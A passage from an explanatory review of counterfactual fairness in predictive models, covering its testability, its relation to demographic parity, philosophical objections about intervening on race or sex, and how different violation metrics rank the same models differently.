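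Silva's example of a model that scores people relative to their own group shows how much this matters. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups, and let ρ be the correlation between the score a person would have under A = 0 and the score the same person would have under A = 1. For someone whose actual score is x, the counterfactual score has

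mean = ρx and variance = 1 − ρ²

For a patient with a score of 2, the counterfactual score is exactly 2 if ρ = 1, averages 1 if ρ = 0.5, and is exactly −2 if ρ = −1. The model is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1, and no data can confirm that ρ has this value.

Demographic parity can still serve as a one-way test. Where the first proof applies, a model whose predictions differ between groups cannot be counterfactually fair. However, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* warns that demographic parity is vulnerable to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups. At Berkeley, women had a lower overall admission rate largely because they applied to more competitive departments.

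Rosenblatt and Witter also compared methods on the law-school data. Two simple methods convert each student's position within a group into the same position in the whole population, one using standard deviations and the other using ranks. They tested whether predictions were similarly distributed across four groups defined by race and sex. A very small p-value is evidence against demographic parity.

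| Method | Error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.881 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Standard deviations within groups | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Ranks within groups | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The simple methods were more accurate than Level 2 and passed the same test. But Level 2 ranked a sample of 40 Black men very differently from the simple methods. Two models can therefore satisfy demographic parity and still rank individuals differently, which weakens the claim that the criteria are basically the same.

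The Level 3 result shows that data can sometimes refute a causal model. In an appendix to the original paper, Kusner and colleagues note that if a feature is a multiple of A plus an independent error term, a predictor based on that error term must satisfy demographic parity. The Level 3 predictor clearly did not, so the equations used to compute its residuals were probably wrong.

### Parity at each level of a latent variable

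Generali Lince and colleagues took a middle position in 2026. They proved that their version of counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity among people with the same value of the latent variable U, such as students of equal ability. Anyone who knows U can therefore test for it with ordinary statistics. The proof requires that U is independent of group membership, A, and that a person's features and group determine U exactly.

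Their experiments show why overall parity is not enough. In the simulation where A reverses the effect of the latent variable, a method that enforced overall parity removed all of the difference between groups but left a quarter of the unfairness at equal levels of the latent variable. In the law-school data, with ability inferred by a neural network, the same method cut the overall difference by more than 99% but made the unfairness at equal ability 16.6 times as large as the baseline's. With ability inferred from a causal model, it removed 91% of that unfairness. Whether the method appears to reduce unfairness therefore depends heavily on how the analyst estimates ability.

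This version is testable partly because it is a weaker requirement. It redraws the chance part of a record for the counterfactual person instead of keeping it fixed. If the blood test result were pure chance, the risk model would count as fair even if changing A reversed every patient's result, because half of each group would still get a flag. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the hospital regards such variation as part of the patient or as noise.

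### Whether anyone can intervene on race or sex

Some critics reject the counterfactual itself. Fawkes and colleagues cite Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) and Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) for the view that causal models may misrepresent what race and sex are. According to Rosenblatt and Witter, Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that counterfactual fairness may require an incoherent theory of social categories.

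Fawkes and colleagues explain the difficulty with two accounts of race. On the constructivist account, which is common in the social sciences, race is a social reality tied to historical differences in wealth, opportunity and well-being. A patient's neighbourhood may then be part of what race means for that patient, and it is unclear what changing race alone would mean. On the essentialist account, race is a narrower trait fixed at birth. But a child's race is correlated with the family's education, income and neighbourhood, none of which the trait causes, so race (A) is not independent of the background variables.

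The result of a counterfactual fairness test can depend on whether the patient's neighbourhood changes along with race. Suppose a model gives a Black patient from a poor neighbourhood a 12% risk of heart disease. It might give 11% for a white patient from the same neighbourhood and 7% for a white patient from a typical white neighbourhood. Either white patient could be described as the same patient with a different race, and the data do not determine which one the criterion requires.

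Silva describes this as an old objection that people keep raising. In his view, race having many components does not rule them all out as causes. He makes this point only in a footnote and refers readers to other work for the detailed argument.

Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023) offer a fuller defence in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*. They argue that a process discriminates against a person only if that person's chance of receiving the same treatment would have been different had they belonged to another socially important group. In one of their examples, a company buys machines that only people at least 1.75 metres tall can operate, and many women lose their jobs. Because sex affects height, a woman would have had a higher chance of keeping her job had she been male. In another example, a parole algorithm uses only age, which is the only predictor of reoffending, and men and women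 happen to differ in age. Changing a prisoner's sex would not change the decision, so they see no discrimination, although the system might be unfair in other ways.

Loi and colleagues treat this condition as necessary but not sufficient for discrimination, and they do not defend counterfactual fairness as a full account of fairness. They discuss a job that requires fluent Spanish. A non-Hispanic applicant who fails the language test might have passed if he had been Hispanic, but the test is not unfair. Loi and colleagues explain why the counterfactual question matters morally, but they assume that one can switch a person's group while keeping the causal structure of the world fixed. The constructivist critics doubt that this is possible.

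Another reply is to change only the attribute that a decision-maker perceives or a form records. Researchers then don't have to imagine a different life, and they can run the experiment, as they do when they swap a patient's sex in a description given to a language model. Fawkes and colleagues consider this reading for law-school applicants. They argue that if the question is what would happen to the same applicant with a different sex at the moment of application, the right counterfactual is an attribute flip, which leaves grades and test scores unchanged because they came earlier.

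This makes the criterion testable, but only by narrowing it to the model's response to a label.

### Different metrics rank the same models differently

Researchers who agree on the counterfactuals still have to choose how to summarise the changes. Suppose three models each predict risk for 100 patients and raise an alarm above a threshold. When A changes, model 1's predicted risk shifts by 4 percentage points for every patient, but nobody crosses the threshold. Model 2's predicted risk shifts by 2 points for 10 patients, and all 10 cross it. Model 3's predicted risk shifts by 60 points for one patient, who crosses the threshold, and stays the same for the others.

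| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change, in points | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average squared change | 16.0 | 0.4 | 36.0 |
| Alarms changed | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest change, in points | 4 | 2 | 60 |

Model 1 looks least fair by average change, and model 3 looks least fair by the largest change. Model 2 looks least fair by changed alarms but is the best of the three on every other measure.

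Published studies measure violations of counterfactual fairness differently. Kilbertus and colleagues use the average squared change in the prediction, whereas *The Fragility of Fairness* defines counterfactual unfairness as the share of predictions that change. Rosenblatt and Witter require that a prediction change by no more than a tolerance ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With a tolerance of 3 points, model 1 fails for all 100 patients and model 3 fails for one. With a tolerance of 5 points, model 1 passes for all patients and model 3 still fails for one.

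If an alarm triggers treatment, the share of changed alarms matters most. If doctors see the predicted risk, the size of the changes matters too. The largest change for any patient best reflects the criterion's aim of protecting each individual, but one badly simulated patient can determine it. The worst case that Kilbertus and colleagues report is instead an average over people under the worst causal model they find, so it could be low even if the change for one person is large.
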